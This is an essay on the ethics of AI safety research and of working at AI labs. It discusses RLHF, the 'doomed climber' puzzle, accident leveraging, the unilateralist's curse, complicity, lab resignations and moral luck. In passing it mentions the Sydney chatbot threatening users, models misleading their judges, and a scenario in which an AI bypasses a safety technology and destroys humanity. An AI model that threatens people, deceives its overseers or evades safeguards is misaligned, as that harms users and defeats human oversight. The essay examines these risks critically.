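Safety research, like open competition between laboratories, can speed up AI development. From 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. Christiano wanted a basic method of making models do what people want, so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as models that mislead the people who judge them. OpenAI then used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which attracted an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its release in November 2022.

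Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He guessed that his own work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner. He also thought that slowing AI by keeping it less useful would only leave people unprepared, because progress would be faster and more abrupt once they noticed what the models could do.

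One critic replied that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, and that RLHF was the main reason for its success. Christiano doubted this. He thought a model trained on examples of good conversations instead would have done about as well, and that ChatGPT impressed people mostly because it was easy to use and they hadn't realised how good such models already were. But when the critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, Christiano agreed that ChatGPT could have added $10 billion. He estimated that if OpenAI hadn't released it, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later.

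The critic later pointed to Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that insulted and threatened some of its users in early 2023. One observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, the critic argued, RLHF was what made a chatbot good enough to sell. This is a good objection to Christiano's claim that other methods would have worked about as well, though it depends on the observer's guess.

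Even a loss of a few weeks can be weighed against the benefit. Suppose that powerful AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that safety research reduces this risk by a tenth each year. Losing four weeks of research then adds about 0.15 percentage points to the risk. RLHF was worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than that. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Christiano was also judging his own work, so someone else needs to check his low estimate of the harm. He still did better than most people in his position, since he gave figures that others could dispute and revised them when they did.

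### The doomed climber

Christiano's critics accuse one line of safety research of backfiring. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a much more general argument. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her to climb higher, but it wouldn't stop her from falling eventually. If you refuse, she may break a few bones, but if you help, she may die. They think that you should refuse, and that we may be in the same position with AI. Their argument has four premises:

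1. There will be a serious AI failure, meaning one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which each looks reasonable but the conclusion seems absurd. They don't object to safety measures in general. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't make scalpels more dangerous in future, so the second and third premises don't apply to it.

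They consider three replies. Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. The answer is that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction. Even if safety usually stays ahead of danger, one brief lapse could cause disaster once systems are very powerful.

Mitigators accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. This challenges the second premise, because a high fall into a net may do less harm than a low fall onto rocks. Cappelen and colleagues answer that efforts to limit damage depend on the same fallible people, and that nothing can bring back the dead. They concede that their argument does not apply to some measures. For example, handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber go higher, but she could also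 grab them as she fell.

Holists say we should consider everything that happens, not just the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but you should obviously still save it. Cappelen and colleagues describe holists as rejecting the third premise. In this example, though, the second premise fails, because a larger first attack doesn't mean more deaths overall.

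They reply to the example that later disasters may not be inevitable, since losing the village might make people protect the town. This is fair, but the argument against safety then depends on early failures preventing later ones. A broken ankle ends the climb, but after an AI accident developers might only make a few repairs and release a new version.

A calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a safety measure would prevent an accident that kills 10,000 people, but that AI development would then continue, with a 20% chance of a later disaster that kills a million. That amounts to 200,000 expected deaths. Without the measure, the accident happens, and there is some chance, s, that it persuades people to stop. The expected number of deaths is then

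10,000 + (1 − s) × 200,000

This is lower than 200,000 only if s is above 5%. Since the example assumes a 20% chance of disaster rather than a certainty, the argument can hold without the first premise, but it requires the second.

If the later disaster could kill all 8 billion people, the accident would need only about a one-in-160,000 chance of stopping development. With probabilities so small, it is just as easy to imagine the accident having the opposite effect, such as starting a military race. An equally small chance of that could cancel the benefit, so the low threshold may strengthen the argument less than it seems to.

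Whether the third premise holds depends on the safety measure. RLHF made models more useful and may have attracted money to build stronger ones. Isolating an agent during a test does more to limit the harm it can cause. The argument is therefore a good reason to ask whether each safety project mainly helps developers build more powerful systems, but not a reason to give up safety work.

### Accidents as warning shots

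Some people expect an AI accident to change minds. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists a worldwide ban on dangerous AI research as one of humanity's main routes to survival, and accidents as among the most likely ways to get one. In one of its scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed, development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system bypasses the technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned the research in time.

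They conclude that some safety work should move from preventing accidents to what they call accident leveraging, which means making it more likely that an accident or near-accident leads to a ban. A ban is more likely if the accident is large, AI clearly caused it, and developers can't easily fix the fault. History is not very encouraging. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended travel by airship, but road accidents kill more than a million people a year without leading to a ban on cars.

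Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is ethical to greatly increase the risk of serious accidents to win support for a ban that may never happen and may not be needed. They also have practical objections to this proposal. Companies can describe a small accident as a technical fault, while a very large one may come too late. A dangerous system might also behave well until it is too powerful to stop, and so give no warning. The Hugging Face breach fits their first practical objection. OpenAI itself called it a warning shot, but it led to short pauses and lawsuits rather than a ban.

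Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they had never proposed causing accidents, only making good use of those that happen. They also denied that they would be allowing accidents in the morally relevant sense. They said people typically allow an accident in that sense if others would ordinarily expect them to help and they know they could have prevented it. Without these conditions, everyone would be allowing accidents all the time, since nobody does everything possible to prevent them.

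This is a good answer for a campaigner who drafts a law and waits for the public to take an interest. After thalidomide, people used the tragedy to argue for stricter drug laws, and nobody thinks they wronged the injured children. But the answer doesn't suit a safety engineer who knows how to prevent a particular accident, because others expect her to prevent it. The paper itself says that the need to leverage accidents doesn't mean we should let any given accident happen.

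They are less cautious about regulation, and suggest that people who want to leverage accidents may have reason to prefer making companies pay for accidents afterwards over requiring a licence before release, since making companies pay afterwards is less likely to prevent accidents. Someone who supported the weaker rule for that reason would be relying on the victims' deaths to bring about the ban. She would be in much the same position as the researcher who lets an agent attack a hospital to frighten governments into action, though further from the harm and less sure it would happen. She would also have to hide her reasons, because few people would listen to a campaigner who had wanted the accident.

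Sterri and Skjelbred propose using mass unemployment instead. If AI replaces workers quickly enough, they argue, angry labour movements might force governments to ban further research. In the short run, this might mean supporting faster automation and opposing measures that would cushion workers. They admit that the plan is ethically dubious, but consider it better than using accidents, because firms are normally permitted to replace workers with machines and most people eventually benefit.

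Their comparison is weaker than it looks, because a firm that buys a machine doesn't want its former workers to suffer, whereas a campaigner who opposes help for the unemployed needs them to suffer so that they will protest. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also doubt that the plan would work. The Luddites failed to stop textile machines, and AI becomes harder to ban as an economy depends more on it.

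### When a dangerous precaution is justified

Some dangerous precautions are nevertheless right. Firefighters burn strips of forest so that a larger fire will have nothing to feed on, although these fires occasionally escape. The law of self-defence and Saunders's rules for racing suggest five conditions for an act of this kind:

1. **Reasonable belief.** The person has good evidence that the danger is real.
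2. **Necessity.** The danger will probably remain unless somebody acts.
3. **Proportion.** The danger she prevents is clearly greater than the one she creates.
4. **No safer means.** She has tried, or has good reason to rule out, less dangerous ways of preventing it.
5. **Continued checking.** She keeps finding out whether the other conditions still hold, and can stop if they don't.

Einstein and Szilard did fairly well in 1939. They had evidence that Germany was interested in uranium, they were careful not to exaggerate it, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been terrible. There were safer ways to hinder a German bomb, and the Allies later used some, such as sabotaging heavy water production in Norway, but nobody could be sure these would be enough. The Manhattan Project did worst at continuing to check whether Germany was close to a bomb. Saunders suggests that the Allies could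 have known sooner that it was not, and when they did find out, the project had no plan for stopping.

Checking is hard because people in a race tend to overestimate their rivals. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had very few. Saunders calls this mistake "racing your own shadow". If people cite China as a reason to hurry, for example, he would want them to study what China is actually building.

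The condition of proportion needs a margin for error. Saunders thinks benefits 1.1 times as great as the risks would not justify a dangerous act, but benefits ten times as great might. The director compares a 7.6% risk with a 6% risk, a ratio of only about 1.3. To reach a ratio of ten, she would have to reduce the risk from her own system to 0.76%.

She must also show that she had no safer means. Saunders suggests that a racer should at least try negotiation, even if it will probably fail, because it takes little compared with racing and is certain to fail if nobody tries it. She could also try to hire her rival's best researchers, or offer to help the rival with safety. Her earlier part in the race also counts against her. In American law, the Model Penal Code allows people to break the law to avoid a greater harm, but it limits this defence if they recklessly or negligently created the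 need for it. If her laboratory's success made the rival hurry, she is partly responsible for the emergency she says forced her to act.

### What rivals do in response

The director might object that her rival decided to hurry, and that she can't be responsible for other people's decisions. The law has a similar idea, called an intervening act. If a second person freely and deliberately does something harmful, this can break the chain of causation between the first person's act and the harm. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the supplier's conviction for manslaughter because the other man was an adult who had freely chosen to inject himself.

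An intervening act doesn't always free the first person from liability. In *R v Pagett* (1983), a man used a girl as a shield while shooting at police, who fired back and killed her. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for manslaughter because the officers were defending themselves and so had not, in law, acted freely. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), boys in custody escaped from an island while their guards slept, and damaged a yacht. The boys chose to escape, but the House of Lords held that the guards could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care because preventing escapes was part of their job.

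Unlike the police in *Pagett*, the managers of a rival laboratory are not being shot at, so they are to blame if they take too little care, even though they may feel that they have to respond to a competitor's launch. The first laboratory can still be to blame as well, because several people can be fully to blame for the same harm. If OpenAI's managers could foresee that releasing ChatGPT would make Google and Microsoft hurry, they should have counted that as a reason against the release. Christiano wrote that one could reasonably call the release a really destructive decision. He had left OpenAI almost two years earlier and did not make that decision, so he is less responsible for it than the managers are. But he could foresee that a method for making models more useful would end up in products.

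The director has a particular reason to accept responsibility for how others respond to her launch. Her whole case for building rests on a prediction that the rival will launch if she doesn't. If she can predict her competitors well enough to justify building, she can also be expected to predict that a third laboratory will speed up when she launches. She therefore can't disclaim responsibility for that response by saying that the laboratory chose freely.

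There must be some limit to people's responsibility for how others react to what they do. Otherwise, reckless people could control careful ones by threatening to respond badly to decent acts, which would make those acts blameworthy. Suppose the rival announces that it will remove all its safeguards if the director campaigns for a pause. She should take the threat into account, but if she campaigns anyway and the rival carries it out, most of the blame belongs to the rival.

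### The unilateralist's curse

Other people's decisions also matter when everyone wants the same thing. In early 1939 Szilard urged fellow physicists not to publish results about chain reactions, in case they helped Germany. Most of those he approached in the United States eventually agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its results, and one group was enough to make the information public.

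Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several people can do something that affects everyone. Suppose that the act would be harmful, and that each of N people has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If they judge independently and each acts on her own judgement, the chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With five people who are each 10% likely to misjudge, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With ten people it is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%. The harm happens because the most mistaken person determines the outcome, even though nobody in the example is selfish or unusually careless. If they all rely on the same evidence, their mistakes will tend to coincide, and the chance will be closer to 10%.

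The same calculation applies when any one person can spoil something good. If five laboratories have agreed on a worthwhile pause, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to break it, the pause has only a 59% chance of surviving. Commercial pressure makes this worse, because it pushes every laboratory's judgement towards breaking the pause.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence and try to agree, or defer to the group. Someone who can't consult the others can require a higher estimated value before she acts. In one version of their model, the true value of an act and each person's error in judging it both typically vary by about one unit. A person on her own should act if she estimates the value to be above zero, but if four people could act,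 each should act only if her estimate is above one. The threshold is higher because someone who alone wants to go ahead has probably overestimated the benefits.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have often done a great deal of good. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands when most of his profession saw no need to, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have had good effects if everyone had followed it throughout history.

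There is good reason not to apply the principle against acting alone to everything. Semmelweis would have done little harm if he had been wrong about washing hands, and other doctors could have gone back to their old habits. Rotblat acted alone when he left Los Alamos, but leaving put nobody in danger. The principle is most useful when a mistake would be irreversible and harm other people. Petrov's case is harder because a mistake in either direction could have been disastrous, so he could not have used the principle to decide what to do.

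If the director's system causes a catastrophe, her decision to build it can't be undone, and almost everyone who suffers will be outside her laboratory. If other careful laboratories could have built such a system first for the same reason and chose not to, she should ask what they know that she doesn't about the risk.

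## When many people contribute and each could be replaced

The director's defence depends on what her rival would have done, and many people who helped to develop AI say something similar about their own work. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to systems such as ChatGPT, left Google in 2023 and said that part of him regretted his life's work. As The Verge's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google with regrets and fears* reports, he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. People who use this excuse may be making any of three claims:

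1. My act made no difference to the outcome, so it wasn't wrong.
2. My act made only a small difference, so I am less to blame.
3. Things would have been worse if I had stayed out, so I was right to take part.

People often shift between claiming that they made no difference and claiming that they made things better, although both can't be true. Hinton seems to have meant that he made no difference, since he didn't suggest that another scientist would have done the work more dangerously. The director says that staying out would have made things worse.

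The excuse is also rarely completely true. Other researchers were working on neural networks, so someone else would probably have made Hinton's discoveries, but perhaps a few years later. If so, he brought the technology forward and left everyone less time to prepare for it.

### When nobody makes a difference

Suppose a contributor is right that their part made no difference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died. If that meant neither had acted wrongly, then no one would have done wrong even though the man was murdered.

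Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. He attributed the harm to the smallest group of people who could have prevented it by all acting differently. Here, that group is the two people who fired. If five laboratories each release a system that would have caused the same catastrophe alone, the group is all five, and none of them can excuse itself on the grounds that the other four would have caused the catastrophe anyway.

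Jonathan Glover discussed a related problem in 1975, with a story quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013). A hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each bandit eats one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit goes home pleased to have harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as the week before.

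Glover answered the bandits' argument with his principle of divisibility. If it takes a hundred acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so a bandit who takes one bean from each of a hundred plates has taken the equivalent of a whole lunch.

He didn't apply this principle to harms that happen only when a total passes a threshold, as when a candidate wins an election. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), he thought that someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder, whereas someone who doesn't vote leaves the other voters no worse off. But the college's notes argue that it can be unfair not to do your part even if nobody else has to work harder. A laboratory that breaks a pause because it expects the pause to collapse anyway is unfair in this way to the laboratories that keep their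 word.

Kagan (2011) discusses cases in which many people together cause a bad result but no individual seems to affect it. He argues that each person usually has some chance of affecting it. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on his orders, but one in every 25 causes him to order 25 chickens, so each purchase adds an average of one chicken to his orders.

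The same reasoning applies to an AI project that would fail if enough engineers refused to work on it. Suppose the project has a 5% chance of killing 100 million people, or 5 million expected deaths. If one engineer's refusal has a 1-in-10,000 chance of stopping the project, it prevents 500 deaths on average. Nobody knows the real probability. Engineers could ignore this argument if they were certain that refusing would change nothing, but few people can be certain of that.

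However, Parfit didn't think it was always wrong to help cause a harm that would have happened anyway. In another of his cases, someone has poisoned a man, who will soon die in pain. A second person can save a stranger's life, but only by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought the second person should do it, because the poisoned man loses nothing and the stranger lives. Someone else's wrongdoing can therefore change what we ought to do, provided that our act benefits someone.

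### George's job offer

Bernard Williams tested this idea with the example of George, who could make a weapons programme slightly less dangerous by joining it. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* reproduces the example. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and the strain his wife's job puts on the family is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the work will go on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who would do the research with more enthusiasm.

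A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on everyone's well-being, will say that George should take the job because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Williams objects that this treats George as responsible for what the other man would do. He uses the term "negative responsibility" for the underlying idea that we are as responsible for our omissions as for our actions.

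According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), Williams objected that this idea makes us responsible for too much, including what other people choose to do, and that nobody can live by it and keep their integrity. By integrity he meant acting from the commitments that matter most to a person. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the convictions he has built his life around, and Williams thought it absurd to expect him to drop it because someone else's plans had changed the calculation.

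Williams thought other considerations could sometimes outweigh integrity. In his other example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one of them. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, but that it was wrong to treat the decision as obvious.

Consequentialists can answer that people who might die from George's weapons don't care what the makers believed. If refusing makes their deaths more likely, George is putting his own moral purity ahead of their lives. A consequentialist might also count George's distress as a reason to refuse. Williams anticipated this and replied that if taking the job is right, the consequentialist has to regard the distress as a mistake, and it would be strange to give it much weight.

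Peter Railton gave a better answer in 1984, arguing that consequentialists needn't calculate before every decision. People with strong commitments may do more good overall, even if they sometimes bring about a worse result. If most chemists refused weapons work as a matter of character, weapons programmes would be slower and more expensive. On this view, George may be the kind of person a consequentialist should want him to be, even if he makes the wrong choice this time.

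The case for taking the job is also weaker because George can reduce the danger only by doing the job worse than the other man would. He would have to do poor work for years while being paid to do good work, and never come to enjoy it or want a promotion. A safety researcher at an AI company is in a better position because she was hired to reduce the danger and can do so by being good at her job.

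### Many hands

George knows what the laboratory is for, but in many organisations people contribute to a disaster without meaning to take part in anything harmful. On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. Another crewman had noticed that they were open but didn't think closing them was part of his duties. The first officer didn't make sure that anyone had closed them, the captain assumed that someone had, and the company's managers had dismissed requests for a warning light on the bridge. Prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. To convict the company, they had to show that one of its senior people was personally guilty, and the trial collapsed in 1990.

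Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify anyone who is responsible for the result. He thought it was a mistake to blame only the person at the top, because other officials often shape the decision. He also thought it was wrong to blame the whole organisation, because its members may then have little reason to behave better. He preferred to ask what each person contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely. In an AI company, this could mean blaming one manager for shortening a test and another for setting up a system in which nobody had to read the results.

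### Joining in and helping

Thompson's questions leave open how much a person has to contribute before she shares the blame for what others do. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argued that taking part intentionally is enough. He discussed the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when hundreds of aircraft started a firestorm that killed tens of thousands. The fire would have been much the same without any one crew, but each crew meant to do its part in burning the city, so Kutz held them all accountable. He didn't think everyone should treat them all alike, though, since a survivor might reasonably feel differently about a navigator than about the commander who planned the raid.

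In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin instead graded people's contributions. Roughly, they multiply together how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is for helping, and how much her help contributes. They then add something if she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A helper who had no idea what she was contributing to scores zero, while one whose help was essential scores highly even if she disliked the result.

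Lepora and Goodin also thought that being complicit can be right. After the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, many of the killers fled to refugee camps in what was then Zaire, where they took control of the camps and stole some of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left, while other aid agencies stayed because the refugees needed them. Lepora and Goodin thought that the agencies that stayed did help the killers, but that the lives these agencies saved may have justified it.

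Suppose an AI company releases a system that it had good reason to think was dangerous, and the system kills thousands of people. On both theories, the chief executive is clearly one of the wrongdoers rather than someone who helped them, because she planned the release, knew about the danger and could have stopped it. It makes no difference that the board could have appointed someone else who would have released the system too.

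The company's safety researcher is a harder case. Yoshua Bengio counts safety staff among the people who contribute to the danger, and on Kutz's view it matters that her tests were a step in the company's plan to release the system. If she found the danger and argued against the release, Lepora and Goodin would give her a low score, because her work made the system safer and she didn't share the company's purpose. But if she signed a report that played down the danger, and the company needed that report to release the system, her help was essential.

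An investor's contribution depends on when and how she invested. Someone who funded the company in its first year, when nobody else would, may have made the system possible. An investor who bought a few shares from another shareholder on the stock market gave the company no money, though she chose to profit from what it was doing. People who buy shares directly from a company help pay for its work, and in September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time.

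An ordinary user pays a small monthly fee, has no say in what the company builds, and doesn't intend to help build a dangerous system. Under both theories, she would bear little or no blame unless she knew about the danger and could easily have used something else. This doesn't apply to a user who removes the system's safeguards or asks it to do harm.

### Joining a company one fears

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, worked for about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risks. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help decide what character and values its Claude models should have. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains why he took the job and gives many reasons against taking it. He puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He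 also believes that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that there is a serious chance Anthropic will play an important part in human extinction.

He joined because the work suits him and because AI companies can do useful things outsiders can't, such as studying the most advanced models and sharing evidence of danger. He thinks the world is probably better off with Anthropic than without it, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He also thinks the only viable reason for anyone to try to build superintelligence now is that someone else may build it otherwise. He adds that this argument, which is also the director's, is easy to misuse, for instance by people who just want to be involved.

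Carlsmith doesn't think his choice depends on whether Anthropic does more good than harm. Someone who joins a harmful organisation will usually help it do more harm, he says, but a particular job can have the opposite effect. He recognises that such a job could be wrong even if it had good results. He answers that he knows safety researchers at companies he trusts less than Anthropic, and they seem to him to be acting rightly. This isn't a strong argument, because anyone who doubts that Carlsmith should join will have the same doubt about them.

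He also considers the idea that the race is like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would do better by racing but all would be safer if none did. Some people think that everyone in that position should act as they want the others to act, so Anthropic should stop. Carlsmith replies that some competitors have said they would continue whatever anyone else did, so there is no common policy for Anthropic to join. He may be right about them, but a thief can't justify a burglary by pointing out that other thieves won't stop. To justify taking part, he still has to argue that his own work reduces the danger.

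One commenter said the essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and suggested that Carlsmith could have campaigned for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently. Other critics doubt that the race would go on regardless. *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars should close and announce that its product could end the human race. Its competitors might well carry on, but governments would find such an announcement hard to ignore.

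Some people join AI companies so they can warn the public when the danger becomes acute. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* is sympathetic to this plan but gives two reasons to doubt that it will work: companies are likely to keep the most important information from junior staff, and an employee can give such a warning only once. Ishual and Bagiński, in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, urge safety staff who would prefer a ban to say so openly. Carlsmith has largely done this. Before he joined Anthropic, he agreed with the company that he could write freely about AI but would need approval to write about his own work there. He says he would have a strong reason to leave if he found he couldn't write as he wanted.

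### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and hoped to study poetry. He was proud of his work there, which included developing defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* quotes his letter to colleagues, in which he said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation.

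Gizmodo mocked the letter for its vagueness. Sharma doesn't seem to have claimed that leaving would make AI safer. His reason was closer to George's, since he wanted to live by his principles. If someone equally good took over his work, he could leave without putting anyone in more danger. Someone who is easy to replace has good reason to feel free to leave useful work, though being replaceable is a poor excuse for doing harmful work.

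Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. In the statement quoted by CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he said that people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to build the technology themselves because no one else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive and could help justify pushing ahead.

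Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of its shares, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes him as one of hundreds of similar researchers, and Anthropic could presumably replace him. But a replaceable person's choice can still have an effect. His post had more than 150 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026), and by the end of that week the heads of rival laboratories had publicly agreed that AI development should slow down.

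Coxon can't take all the credit for this, because the summer's hacking incidents had already alarmed many people. Most resignations have much less effect. Joe Benton, a member of Anthropic's safety team, left in late August and attracted far less attention. Coxon's case still shows that people can be wrong when they feel sure that refusing would change nothing, because a company can replace an employee's work more easily than it can answer what he says when he leaves.

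Two senior colleagues who stayed agreed with much of what he said. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was more shocked by replies like these than by the resignation.

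Staying isn't necessarily worse than leaving. If Hubinger's research reduces the danger more than his presence increases it by helping Anthropic race, he has a justification that Coxon lacked for most of his career, when Coxon was making models more capable. But Hubinger, Marks and Coxon could not later say they hadn't known about the danger. A friend had tried to persuade Coxon to give up pretraining because it might be dangerous, and he carried on, assuming that governments would slow things down if they ever had to.

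### Is shared blame divided?

Hinton's excuse is no defence if it means only that he made no difference, because both of the people who shot Parfit's victim could say the same. It is more reasonable to ask for less blame because one played a small part. A junior engineer who fixed a few errors in a dangerous system has done less wrong than the executive who released it. She is less to blame because she did and decided little, regardless of how many colleagues she had or how quickly the company could have replaced her.

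If blame were divided among the people who took part, wrongdoers could reduce their guilt by recruiting more accomplices. Suppose four men push an occupied car off a cliff. Each is guilty of a whole murder and would be no less guilty if a fifth man had helped. The bean bandits are different because each bean was taken by only one of them. If twice as many bandits had shared the same food, each would have stolen half as much. A catastrophe caused by one AI system is more like the car case, since nobody can say which engineer caused which deaths.

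Each person can therefore be fully to blame for her own part in a catastrophe, though some parts are much worse than others. Compensation is different because the victims' losses add up to a fixed sum. A court can divide that sum among the people responsible, or make one of them pay it all and let her recover some from the others, but the victims shouldn't collect it twice.

The claim that staying out would have made things worse can justify taking part, if the person had good evidence for it and no safer way to help. It is also the hardest of the three claims to establish, because the person must show what would have happened without them. The director's justification depends on this claim, and her engineers largely rely on her to establish it. If she was right to build the system, they were probably right to help her. Even if she was wrong, an engineer who asked how she had arrived at 6%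 and got a careful answer has a fairly good excuse, but one who never asked because someone else would have taken the job anyway does not.

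## Whether the outcome changes the blame

In the director case, the catastrophe happens, though the director had put its probability at only 6%. Imagine a second director with the same evidence and the same rival, who builds a system with the same risk. Her system runs without incident, and newspapers praise her for beating a reckless competitor. If building was wrong, most people would blame the first director for one of the worst disasters in history. It is less clear what they should think of the second, who made the same decision and was lucky.

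### The puzzle of moral luck

Philosophers usually discuss this with drivers. Two truck drivers have put off having their brakes checked, for equally long and with equally little excuse. A child runs in front of one truck, and the driver can't stop in time and kills her. The other driver gets home safely. Most people find each of the following claims plausible on its own:

1. We are to blame only for what we control, so two people can't differ in how much they are to blame merely because of something that neither of them controlled.
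2. How an act turns out is partly outside our control. Neither driver decided whether a child would run into the road.
3. The driver who killed the child is more to blame than the driver who got home.

These can't all be true. Bernard Williams named the problem "moral luck" in 1976, expecting the phrase to sound like a contradiction, and Thomas Nagel developed it in a 1979 article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes Nagel's four kinds of luck. Resultant luck is luck in how an act turns out. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. For example, a man who collaborated with the Nazis might have led a blameless life if his employer had sent him to Argentina in 1929. Constitutive luck is luck in a person's character, such as being timid by nature, and causal luck is luck in the earlier events that led a person to act as they did. The two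 drivers differ only in resultant luck, and so do the two directors.

### The case for equal blame

Michael Zimmerman rejects the third claim. He distinguishes how many things a person is to blame for from how much she is to blame. Both drivers are to blame for neglecting their brakes, and the unlucky one is also to blame for a death, but Zimmerman thinks they are to blame to the same degree. Similarly, the unlucky director may be to blame for millions of deaths and the lucky one for none, though neither is a worse person or made a worse decision.

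David Enoch compares moral judgment with how we judge a basketball coach who chooses a player for the last shot of a tied game. If she picks the best shooter and he misses, she still chose well. We can judge how sensibly she decided without knowing whether the ball went in, and Enoch sees no reason we couldn't judge a moral decision the same way.

If blame depended on results, it would presumably also depend on how much a person contributed to them. Matthew Talbert argued in 2024 that we would then, oddly, need the right theory of causation to judge how much blame someone deserves. When two assassins shoot a man and either bullet would have killed him, some theories imply that each assassin contributed less than if both bullets had been necessary, while others imply that each contributed more. Nobody thinks we have to settle which theory is right before we can say how wicked the assassins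 were.

People who believe in equal blame still have to explain why the third claim seems so plausible. Norvin Richards argued in 1986 that we treat the result as evidence. We rarely know how careless a driver was, and an accident suggests that he was more careless than we would otherwise have thought. A made-up example shows how much we can learn from a result. Suppose half of all AI developers are careful and run a 1% risk of catastrophe when they launch a system, and the other half are reckless and run a 20% risk. If a launch ends in catastrophe, the chance that the developer was reckless is

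0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95%

If nothing goes wrong, it is

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.99) ≈ 45%

It is reasonable to suspect a developer after a catastrophe, which is strong evidence about her. But it is a mistake to trust her much more because her system has caused no disaster, since a safe launch hardly changes the 50% we started with.

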